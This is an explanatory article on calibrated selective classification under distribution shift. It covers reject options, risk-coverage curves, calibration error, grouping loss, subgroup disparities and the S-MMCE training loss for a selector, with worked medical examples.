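# Calibrated abstention under distribution shift: rejecting inputs whose confidence estimates cannot be trusted

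## What are abstention, calibration and distribution shift?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for instance chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most current classifiers attach a probability to each answer. Selective classification lets the program withhold some answers so that a doctor or a further test can deal with those inputs. Usually, the program withholds an answer when its probability is low. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) instead proposes withholding answers whose probabilities are unreliable. The aim is for the probabilities of the accepted predictions to match how often the predicted outcomes occur, a property the paper calls selective calibration. The difference between the two criteria matters most when a model is used on data unlike its training data, as when one hospital adopts a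 model from another.

### Abstention

A selective classifier consists of a base model f and a rule g for accepting or rejecting its predictions. The base model is already trained and stays fixed. For each input, it outputs a prediction and a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that prediction. The rule g returns 1 to accept the prediction and 0 to abstain. Usually, each input gets a score, and g rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Many systems use the base model's confidence as the score, but a second trained model, called the selector, can supply it instead.

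The reject option goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 was working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Chow's paper, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), describes a recogniser with one channel for each character and one for rejection. It assigns a loss to every outcome, highest for a misread character, lower for a rejected one and lowest for a correct reading. If all misreadings have the same loss, the average loss is lowest when the recogniser rejects whenever the probability of the most likely character falls below a constant.

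The constant depends on the loss assigned to each outcome. Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error 1 and a rejection c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting is better when p is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with c = 0.2, in which the classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. Chow also proved that a rule of this form gives the fewest errors for any chosen rejection rate. A sequel, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the general relation between the error and rejection rates.

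These results assume that the designer knows the true probabilities. Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic noise statistics are hard to get. A neural network's confidence is likewise only an estimate, and the guarantee does not hold when the threshold is applied to a bad estimate.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the framework that later work uses. Coverage is the share of inputs that the rule accepts. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs alone:

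$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}\,g(X), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl(\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}\,g(X)}$$

Here X is the input, Y its true label and ℓ the loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs.

We can do this by hand with ten invented inputs, which the table lists from highest to lowest confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk when the threshold is just below that input's confidence, so that the system accepts that input and every input above it.

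| Input | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Errors among accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.91 | wrong | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
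| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve, where smaller is better. A threshold of 0.70 cuts the error rate from 30% to 14% but leaves three inputs unanswered. A stricter threshold of 0.90 raises the error rate to 25%, because input 4, a confident mistake, is now one of only four answered inputs.

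*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one, which has the best possible curve because it accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If seven out of ten predictions are correct, the ideal system makes no errors up to 70% coverage. At 80% coverage, it makes one error in eight predictions, while the system in the table makes two. This difference comes entirely from how the score ranks the inputs.

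A user can set the trade-off between risk and coverage by choosing a penalty for rejection, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best policy has the same form in all three cases. It rejects inputs whose expected loss is above a threshold and, if necessary, decides at random whether to reject those exactly at the threshold. Fisch and colleagues have the user set the coverage.

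An abstention rule need not rank inputs by confidence, though. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a setting without noise, in which some classifier in the candidate set is always right, and required a system that never errs. The best rule in that setting rejects an input whenever the candidates that fit all the training data disagree about it, rather than applying a confidence threshold.

### Calibration

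The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. Replace 0.74 by 0.71 in the table and nothing else moves. A doctor who weighs a risky operation against a risk of 74% needs more than the order, and calibration is the name for what is missing: agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. For a yes-or-no outcome, where f(X) is the confidence that the answer is yes (Y = 1), the base model is calibrated if

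$$P\bigl(Y=1 \mid f(X)=\alpha\bigr)=\alpha$$

for every value α that the model produces. Among all patients with a stated risk of 0.3, three in ten go on to have the disease. With more than two classes, the common definition looks only at the top predicted class. Among all inputs whose top class gets confidence 0.7, that class is the right one 70% of the time. The probabilities of the remaining classes may still be wrong.

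Calibration error is the average gap between the two sides of that equation. Some authors, including Fisch and colleagues, also use versions that square the gaps before averaging, which penalises large ones more, or that take the largest gap. With finite data, the usual approach is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin. The five inputs with the highest confidence in the table have a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 4/5, a gap of 0.14. The other five have a mean confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 3/5, a gap of 0.06. The calibration error is therefore 0.10, and the model is overconfident in both bins. Ten inputs are far too few for a serious estimate, and even on large samples the result depends on the choice of bins, which is why *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses binned error only as a secondary measure.

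A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients return within a month, and a model assigns every patient a 20% risk. Its calibration error is zero because the predicted risk matches the actual return rate. But since every patient gets the same score, no threshold can separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Unlike calibration error, it also depends on how well a model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The constant 20% forecast scores 0.16. A model that correctly assigns 5% to half the patients and 35% to the other half is just as well calibrated but scores 0.1375. Fisch and colleagues therefore report the Brier score alongside calibration error.

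When a model is badly calibrated, the simplest repair is recalibration, which means changing the confidence values after training. Temperature scaling does it with a single number T, the temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_k is the network's raw score for class k, and p_k is the resulting probability. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a larger T moves them closer to equal. With two classes and raw scores of 3 and 1, the top class gets 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. The engineer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training.

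Changing T never changes the top class. With two classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence also stays the same, so temperature scaling could remove much of the overconfidence in the ten-input example without changing its risk-coverage curve. With more classes, the ranking can change somewhat, but in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments temperature scaling improved calibration without improving the ranking.

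### Distribution shift

Calibration is always relative to some population. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. It has three common forms.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation of input to label does not. Suppose a hospital with mostly elderly patients adopts a model from a general hospital, and a patient with a given record faces the same risk in both places. The model can still become miscalibrated, because calibration requires its confidence to match the true risk only on average, not for each patient. Say the model gives a 30% risk to a group of younger patients whose true rate is 10%, and also to a group of older patients whose true rate is 50%. The 30% is calibrated in the general hospital, where the two groups are equal in size. If nine in ten of the patients given that figure in the new hospital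 are older, 46% of them fall ill.

Label shift means that the class frequencies change while each class looks the same as before. For example, an epidemic might raise the share of pneumonia among a hospital's X-rays from 10% to 35% without changing how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia for any given image rise by a factor of about 4.8, so the model is now underconfident, and a prediction of 30% should be 67.5%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through a similar case and corrects the predictions by adding a constant to the log-odds of each one, which requires knowing the new class frequencies.

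The remaining form, conditional shift, is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, a hospital might introduce a better treatment for sepsis, so that patients whose records used to correspond to a 40% risk of death now face a 20% risk. The admission records look the same as before, so the hospital can detect the change only from outcomes, which arrive later.

When a model moves to a new hospital, these kinds of shift tend to occur together and are hard to tell apart afterwards. Reweighting the old data can correct for covariate shift, but only if the relation between input and label stays the same and the old data contain the kinds of input found at the new site. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests the different forms of shift as separate hypotheses and does not infer conditional shift merely because one attempt at reweighting has failed.

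In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provided early systematic evidence on how much calibration survives distribution shift. Guo and colleagues had already found that temperature scaling makes neural networks well calibrated on test data from the same source as the training data. To test whether this holds on shifted data, Ovadia and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several other ways of estimating uncertainty, on images, text and online advertising records. For the main image tests, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each to two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

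Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling had a low calibration error under weak distortions and a much higher one under strong ones. It still beat the uncorrected network on these photographs, but ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did better under heavy shift. Five networks were enough for most of the gain. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium and strong distortion.

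The team also took models trained on handwritten digits and tested them on images that were not digits. Most methods still produced high confidence, which is a problem for abstention based on confidence. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that fit more than one class, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. A confidence threshold can catch ambiguous inputs but may miss novel ones.

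Artificial distortions of small photographs are quite different from a change of hospital, and the 2019 networks are old. Newer results are mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for satellite images and fitted the temperature on clear images. Under heavy cloud, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. This is expected, because the temperature was a fixed number chosen without any information about clouds. Ensembles helped somewhat, but the error remained large.

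*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older image classifiers lost calibration under severe shift, as in 2019, while the calibration of newer ones held steady or even improved. This is partly because newer models tend to be underconfident on familiar data. The shift pushes them towards overconfidence, so the two errors partly cancel. How well calibrated they are after the shift depends on the size of that push, which a hospital cannot directly measure without labelled outcomes of its own.

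## What does it mean for accepted predictions to be calibrated?

Fisch and colleagues use an example from lung cancer to explain the limits of abstaining to improve accuracy. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of developing the disease in the next few years. If a classifier must answer yes or no, its best answer is "no cancer", which is right for seven in ten such patients but is of little use to the doctor. The 30% estimate could change the patient's care, provided that about 30% of patients given that estimate develop lung cancer.

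Medical guidelines often base decisions on such figures. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, set a 3% risk as the threshold for urgent referral for suspected cancer, with some exceptions. At that level, "no cancer" is right 97% of the time, but the patient still goes for tests. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* applies a British guideline for larger solid nodules in the lung. The guideline recommends continued surveillance when the risk of malignancy is below 10% and a PET-CT scan otherwise. Doctors use both figures in the same way as the risk in the example, although these concern a cancer that may already be present. If a model assigns a 6% risk to patients whose true rate is 14%, those patients miss the scan, even though the yes-or-no answer would be "no" at either figure.

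Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show how such cut-offs follow from the loss assigned to each mistake. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it, so carrying it minimizes expected loss when p is at least 0.1. Someone who knows only the forecast can use the same cut-off if the forecast is calibrated. People with other losses can use the same forecast with different cut-offs.

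*Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction models, reports that researchers check calibration far less often than they check how well a model ranks patients.

A confidence threshold of 0.8 rejects the patient with a 30% predicted risk of cancer, even if the estimate is trustworthy, because the model's confidence in "no cancer" is only 0.7. It also rejects everyone else whose predicted risk is between 20% and 80%. Selective calibration accepts the patient if the 30% estimate is trustworthy.

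The two aims conflict most sharply at 50%. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) describe 100 people with identical records, exactly 50 of whom have the attribute being predicted. Their classifier must give everyone with the same record the same yes-or-no answer. Either answer would be wrong for half the group, so it abstains. For a system that reports probabilities, however, this is a good case to accept, because 100 outcomes support an estimate of 50%.

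### The definition

Fisch and colleagues call a base model f with an acceptance rule g selectively calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\ g(X)=1\bigr]=\alpha$$

for every confidence α that occurs among the accepted inputs. The outcome Y is 1 or 0, so the left side is the share of accepted inputs with confidence α for which the answer turns out to be yes. The only change from ordinary calibration is the condition g(X) = 1. With more than two classes, the definition again looks only at the top class.

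The definition does not constrain the confidences of rejected inputs, which may be arbitrarily wrong. Fisch and colleagues note that the system may still give its prediction for a rejected input and withhold only the confidence, or attach a warning.

The selective calibration error measures how far a system is from meeting the definition:

$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X),\,g(X)=1]-f(X)\,\bigr|^{q}\ \Big|\ g(X)=1\Bigr]\Bigr)^{1/q}$$

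For q = 1, the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and observed frequency among the accepted inputs. Fisch and colleagues report the error for q = 2 and q = ∞ (the largest gap), which they estimate from bins on real data.

The base model is fixed, so a selector can lower the calibration error in only two ways. It can reject every input at confidence levels where the gap between stated and observed risk is large, for instance every patient with a stated risk near 90%. It can also change the mix of inputs within a level, for instance by rejecting only some of the patients with a stated risk of 30%.

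### A worked example

Fisch and colleagues illustrate the definition with an artificial case that can be calculated exactly. Each input consists of a number X₁, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an independent binary marker X₂. The base model outputs X₁ as its estimate of the probability that Y = 1. This estimate is correct when X₂ = 1, but when X₂ = 0 the true probability is higher by a fixed shift, capped at 1. Suppose the shift is 0.2 and 80% of inputs have X₂ = 1.

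Among inputs with stated probability x, four in five are reliable. The rest are too low by 0.2, or by 1 − x if x is above 0.8. The gap at x is therefore 0.2 × min(0.2, 1 − x), and without rejection its average is

$$0.2\left(\int_0^{0.8}0.2\,dx+\int_{0.8}^{1}(1-x)\,dx\right)=0.2\,(0.16+0.02)=0.036.$$

Fisch and colleagues give the approximation 0.04, which ignores the cap at 1. If the selector accepts an input only when X₂ = 1, coverage is 80%, the predicted probability is correct for every accepted input, and the error is 0.

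A confidence threshold with the same coverage does almost nothing. The model answers "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it, so the least confident fifth of inputs lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Rejecting them removes reliable and unreliable inputs in equal proportion. One accepted input in five is still unreliable, and the average gap is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\left(\int_0^{0.4}0.2\,dx+\int_{0.6}^{0.8}0.2\,dx+\int_{0.8}^{1}(1-x)\,dx\right)=0.25\,(0.08+0.04+0.02)=0.035.$$

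The gap is 0.04 at every confidence between 0 and 0.8, a little above the average. Dropping any fifth of the inputs from that range therefore gives the same slight gain, to 0.035, whether or not they are the least confident ones. No rule that uses only the confidence can do better at 80% coverage, and the information about which inputs to distrust is all in X₂.

For any other selector that ignores X₁, the error is 0.18 times the share of unreliable inputs among those it accepts.

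| Rejected inputs | Coverage | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.036 |
| Half of the unreliable ones | 90% | 0.020 |
| All of the unreliable ones | 80% | 0 |
| The least confident fifth | 80% | 0.035 |
| A quarter of the reliable ones | 80% | 0.045 |

The selector in the last row answers fewer questions than the plain model, and its probabilities are worse on average.

Fisch and colleagues hypothesize that real inputs, though they carry no such marker, often have features that predict whether the model's confidence is inaccurate, and that a selector can learn to use these features.

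### Is there always a selector that helps?

Fisch and colleagues prove that for any base model, any fixed distribution of inputs and outcomes, and any target coverage, some selector reaches at least that coverage with a calibration error no higher than if every prediction were accepted.

The proof constructs one. Let h(r) be the true gap at confidence r, that is, the distance between r and the actual frequency of Y = 1 among inputs with that confidence. Sort the inputs by h. For a target of 80%, find the smallest value λ such that at least 80% of inputs have a gap of λ or less, and accept exactly those inputs. This meets the coverage target by construction. It also accepts or rejects each confidence level as a whole, so the gap at every accepted level stays what it was. The accepted inputs are the ones with the smallest gaps, and their average gap cannot exceed the average over all inputs.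 The same holds for the average of the squares or of any higher power. (The appendix prints one inequality in this argument the wrong way round, but the conclusion stands.)

The selector in the proof requires h, which a hospital could estimate only from patients whose outcomes it already has. Anyone who knew the true frequency at each confidence level could more simply report that frequency in place of the stated confidence, which would remove the calibration error without rejecting any patients.

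An error that is "no higher" may also be the same, as in the worked example. The gap there is exactly 0.04 for 80% of inputs and smaller for the rest, so the smallest λ that covers at least 80% of inputs is 0.04. That λ covers every input, so the selector from the proof accepts everything and the error stays at 0.036. The proof is limited to selectors that accept or reject whole confidence levels, which excludes the selector that uses X₂.

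There may also be no selector that brings the calibration error to zero. If a model overstates every patient's risk by ten percentage points, the average gap is 0.1 in every subset of patients, whatever the choice of g. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for a less contrived case in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*. They assumed a simple two-class model whose confidences are wrong both for ordinary inputs and for a minority of outliers. Selection alone then always leaves some error, because no subset of the data is calibrated to begin with.

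### Errors that cancel

In the earlier example of covariate shift, a stated risk of 30% was calibrated only because two opposite errors cancelled, and they stopped cancelling when the patient population changed. Rejecting inputs can have the same effect. Suppose two equally large groups of patients both get a stated risk of 0.6, but the true rate is 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other. The average rate is 0.6, so the model is perfectly calibrated at that level, even though the stated risk is off by 0.2 in each group.

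Rejecting either group leaves one whose observed rate is 0.2 away from the stated 0.6, which raises the selective calibration error from 0 to 0.2. Partial rejection can also raise the error. If all the rejections come from the group with the higher rate, the error is 0.05 at 80% coverage and 0.2 at 50%.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this hidden error, called grouping loss. Their example is a calibrated cancer model that predicts a probability of 0.6 for two subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The expected Brier score of any model is the sum of a calibration loss, the grouping loss, and an irreducible loss that even the true probabilities would incur. For the two subgroups above, these losses are as follows.

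| Accepted | Observed rate | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Only the 0.8 group | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Only the 0.4 group | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Rejecting a group does not make anyone's stated risk less accurate. It moves the same 0.04 from the grouping column, which calibration error ignores, to the calibration column. The Brier score falls if the remaining group has an outcome rate of 0.8 and rises if the rate is 0.4, because outcomes are easier to predict at 0.8.

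The problem is probably common. Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to estimate a lower bound on grouping loss by dividing the inputs at each confidence level into regions and comparing the observed rates between regions. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, notably under distribution shift.

The example also shows how a description of selective calibration can differ from its formal definition. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes it as rejecting inputs on which the discrepancy between confidence and accuracy is likely to be large. Applied to each input separately, this would mean rejecting both groups, since the prediction is off by 0.2 for each. But the formal definition is satisfied when the system accepts both. A selector can even satisfy the definition by balancing one error against another. If the 0.8 group were three times as large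 as the 0.4 group, the observed rate would be 0.7. Rejecting two thirds of the larger group would restore the rate to 0.6, but the prediction would still be off by 0.2 for every accepted patient.

This makes calibration harder to optimise than accuracy. For accuracy, one ranking of inputs is ideal at every coverage. Zollo and colleagues point out that calibration has no such ranking, because the effect of accepting an input depends on which others the selector accepts. In the two-group example, accepting a patient from the 0.8 group reduces the calibration error if most accepted patients come from the 0.4 group, but increases it if most come from the 0.8 group. A selector tuned for one coverage may therefore do poorly at another.

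It may also be impossible to tell whether errors are cancelling. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, consider X-rays that all get a 50% chance of needing a cast. Perhaps every scan is ambiguous, or half the patients clearly need a cast and the other half do not. If the model cannot tell the scans apart, one label per scan gives the same even split in both cases. Independent opinions from two doctors on each scan would distinguish the cases, because the doctors would always agree on the clear scans and disagree on half of the ambiguous ones. But some outcomes, such as whether a patient develops cancer, can be observed only once. A selector trained on such outcomes can separate the groups only if its input features differ between them.

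### When calibration and accuracy conflict

A selector can also improve calibration by rejecting accurate predictions. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a model that states a confidence of 0.7 for two types of input, but is right 70% of the time on one and 99% of the time on the other. If the two types are equally common, the model's accuracy is 84.5%, and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.145. Rejecting every input of the second type closes this gap, but lowers accuracy to 70%.

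A selector optimized for calibration rejects the inputs on which the model is nearly always right, which reduces the calibration gap to zero but lowers accuracy to 70%. A selector optimized for accuracy would accept only those inputs, if it could identify them, and reach 99% accuracy at the same coverage, with a calibration gap of 0.29.

| Accepted | Accuracy | Average gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
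| Everything | 84.5% | 0.145 | 0.152 |
| Only the inputs with 70% accuracy | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |
| Only the inputs with 99% accuracy | 99% | 0.290 | 0.094 |

The Brier score follows accuracy here. It improves with better calibration and with more predictable outcomes, and the second effect is larger. If calibration error falls while the Brier score rises, the selector may therefore have kept the harder inputs.

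Which result is better depends on the use. Zollo and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable in many applications where people use probabilities to make decisions. An automatic sorting machine acts on the top class and ignores the confidence, so rejecting predictions that are 99% accurate would be wasteful. Even a doctor who relies on the probabilities would be better off seeing "99%" than seeing nothing, if the system could identify the inputs for which that confidence is correct.

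When a model is overconfident on the inputs that are hard for it, rejecting them improves both accuracy and calibration. The conflict between the two comes from underconfidence, which newer image classifiers tend to show on familiar data. Zollo and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy in an experiment on images of cells.

### Subgroups among the accepted

Selective calibration averages over all accepted inputs at each confidence level. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 patients with a stated risk of 30%. Of these, 900 have a true rate of 28%, and the other 100, who share some medical history, have a true rate of 48%. The average across all 1,000 is exactly 30%, so the system is selectively calibrated at that level. But a doctor who specialises in patients with that history would see nearly half of them fall ill. Gopalan and Hu describe the same problem for ordinary calibration, and Fisch and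 colleagues list it among the limitations of their method.

Coverage is also an average. A system that accepts 80% of all patients might accept 95% of a group that makes up four fifths of the population and only 20% of everyone else. O'Neill and Costello argue that confidence thresholds tend to produce such gaps, because models are less confident about groups with few training examples, and minorities are over-represented in those groups. A selector that rejects inputs with untrustworthy confidence estimates could easily produce the same gaps, since sparse data also make those estimates hard to trust.

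Experiments on accuracy show that a group's results can differ greatly from the average. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence-based rejection on five collections of images and text in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. In chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to look for the tube often used to treat fluid around the lung, and so miss patients whose fluid has not been treated. Average accuracy rose in all five collections as the system rejected more inputs. But in a task of recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst-served group fell steadily, because the model was most confident on its mistakes there. In a task about pairs of sentences, every group gained, but as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95%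 for the next one.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. It requires approximate calibration within every group in a large, specified collection, such as all groups definable by a combination of four attributes. The groups may overlap and need not correspond to race, sex or any other protected category. Calibration within every conceivable group would require perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a limited sample. Fisch and colleagues suggest that selective calibration could adopt such a standard.

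With a fixed base model, the stricter standard can greatly reduce coverage. In the two-group example, a prediction of 0.6 is wrong for both groups, whose rates are 0.8 and 0.4, so a selector that had to be calibrated within each group would reject every patient with that prediction. Calibration is also hard to check in small groups. If 6 of 20 accepted patients in a group develop cancer, the observed rate is 30%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 54%.

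## How does a selector learn which confidences to distrust?

The selector in the existence proof relied on the true gap at each confidence level, which nobody knows in advance. Fisch and colleagues instead train a small neural network on labelled examples. Ideally, the base model did not see these examples during its own training, because a network makes fewer mistakes on familiar examples and its confidence there looks better than it is. A few thousand examples are enough; one experiment used 5,000 photographs and another used 6,282 lung scans.

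The selector gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and training should make this score high where the base model's confidence is trustworthy. After training, the engineer sets a threshold on the score using separate tuning data, which need no labels. For now, we assume that all the data come from a single distribution.

### The inputs

The selector receives a short list of numbers about the base model's output and how unusual the input is, not the photograph or scan. The first version of the paper, from August 2022, listed seven such numbers. The final version, from June 2024, added entropy and the local outlier factor.

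| Input to the selector | What it measures | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the top class | Levels at which the base model tends to be wrong, such as an overconfident 0.99 |
| Predicted class | Which class has the highest probability | Classes for which the base model is overconfident |
| Full class probabilities | Probability of every class | Whether the top class has one strong rival or many weak ones |
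| Entropy | Evenness of the class probabilities | The same, as a single number |
| Density estimate | How many training examples lie near the input, and how near | Regions with little training data |
| Isolation forest score | How few random cuts separate the input from other examples | Inputs with rare or extreme values |
| One-class SVM score | Position relative to a boundary around most of the training data | Inputs outside the familiar region |
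| Local outlier factor | Density around the input compared with density around its neighbours | Inputs just outside a tight cluster |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Average distance to the closest training examples | Inputs with no close precedent |

The class probabilities can distinguish predictions that have the same confidence. Suppose a model with ten classes gives its top class 0.6. The entropy is 0.67 if one other class has the remaining 0.4, and 1.55 if the other nine classes share it equally. The model may be reliable in one case and overconfident in the other.

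With only two classes, this extra information disappears. A stated cancer risk of 0.3 determines the predicted class, both class probabilities and the entropy, so in the lung task a selector can distinguish between two patients with the same stated risk only by using the density estimate and the outlier scores.

The density estimate and the outlier scores use the base model's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer, instead of the raw pixels. That list has 128 entries for the small photographs and 256 for the lung scans. Distances between such lists are more meaningful than distances between pixels, but if the base model turns a strange image into an ordinary-looking list, none of these scores will flag it.

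An unusual input can still get an accurate confidence. Fisch and colleagues point out that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. The outlier scores are computed without labels, so on their own they cannot distinguish harmless unusual inputs from harmful ones. The selector must learn the difference from the labelled examples.

Fisch and colleagues tested which of the selector's input features matter by removing them in groups and retraining it on small photographs. Each group made some difference. The confidence features helped most at high coverage and the outlier scores at low coverage, so the two partly complement each other.

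### The network

The selector is a feed-forward network with three layers and 64 units in each hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. A sigmoid function then converts the network's single output into a score between 0 and 1. With ten classes, the network takes 27 numbers as input and has at most about 10,000 adjustable weights.

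Unlike a threshold on one of the inputs, the network can combine them. For example, it can learn that a large distance from the training data matters when confidence is 0.99 but not when it is 0.6.

Fisch and colleagues chose simple, fixed inputs because most of their training sets were small. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they left out the predicted class and the full class probabilities. These would have added 2,000 numbers per photograph and made it easy for the network to memorise its training examples.

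### A calibration error without bins

Training also needs a loss, a number that falls as the selector improves. The binned calibration error is awkward for this purpose because it jumps when a confidence crosses the edge of a bin. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, proposed a measure without bins, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). They used it to train classifiers, not selectors. If R is the confidence f(X), the definition is

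$$\text{MMCE}=\bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-R)\,\phi(R)]\,\bigr\|.$$

The function φ turns each confidence into a vector. The inner product of two such vectors is the kernel k, which measures how similar two confidences are. Fisch and colleagues use the Laplacian kernel

$$k(r,r')=\exp\left(-\frac{|r-r'|}{0.2}\right).$$

It equals 1 for identical confidences, 0.61 for confidences 0.1 apart and 0.08 for confidences 0.5 apart.

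MMCE can be understood through a betting game. Suppose a gambler sees only the stated confidence r and can buy or sell tickets at price r that each pay 1 if the answer is yes. If the gambler buys h(r) tickets, the expected profit is the average of (Y − R)h(R). No strategy makes a profit on average against a calibrated model. MMCE is the highest expected profit among strategies whose size and roughness stay within a fixed limit. *h-calibration* (2025) states the same interpretation mathematically, as a worst case over a family of test functions.

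In practice, the computer compares pairs of examples. For m examples, the estimate is

$$\text{MMCE}^2\approx\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i-r_i)(y_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j).$$

Each example also forms a pair with itself. Two examples with similar confidences raise the total if their errors have the same sign and lower it if the signs differ.

Suppose two of four patients have a stated risk of 0.5, and one of them falls ill. The other two have a stated risk of 0.9, and both fall ill. The errors y − r are 0.5, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The two errors at 0.5 cancel, both when paired with each other and when paired with the errors at 0.9, which leaves (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04. Dividing by 16 and taking the square root gives an MMCE of 0.05. Here that equals the average gap between the observed rate and the stated risk, which is 0 for the patients at 0.5 and 0.1 for those at 0.9.

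Kumar and colleagues proved that MMCE is zero exactly when the model is calibrated, provided the kernel is universal, meaning that functions built from it can approximate any continuous function of the confidence. The Laplacian kernel is universal. They also showed that the MMCE estimate approaches the true value at a rate of one over the square root of the sample size.

The choice of kernel still matters, because a Laplacian kernel gives a consistent measure of calibration while the widely used Gaussian kernel does not, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). The kernel's width is largely a matter of judgement. Kumar and colleagues used 0.4 and Fisch and colleagues used 0.2, so Kumar and colleagues' measure pools a wider range of confidences. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) later developed trainable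 kernel measures for both regression and classification.

### The selective version

Fisch and colleagues adapt MMCE to accepted inputs. Let V be the confidence of an accepted input. Their selective maximum mean calibration error is

$$\text{S-MMCE}=\Bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Y\mid V]-V\bigr|^{q}\,\phi(V)\bigr]\Bigr\|^{1/q}.$$

Besides being restricted to accepted inputs, the formula now averages the outcomes at each confidence level, then raises the size of the gap to a power q, which is 2 in all the experiments. An overconfident level can therefore no longer offset an underconfident one nearby. Fisch and colleagues found that the powers made training easier.

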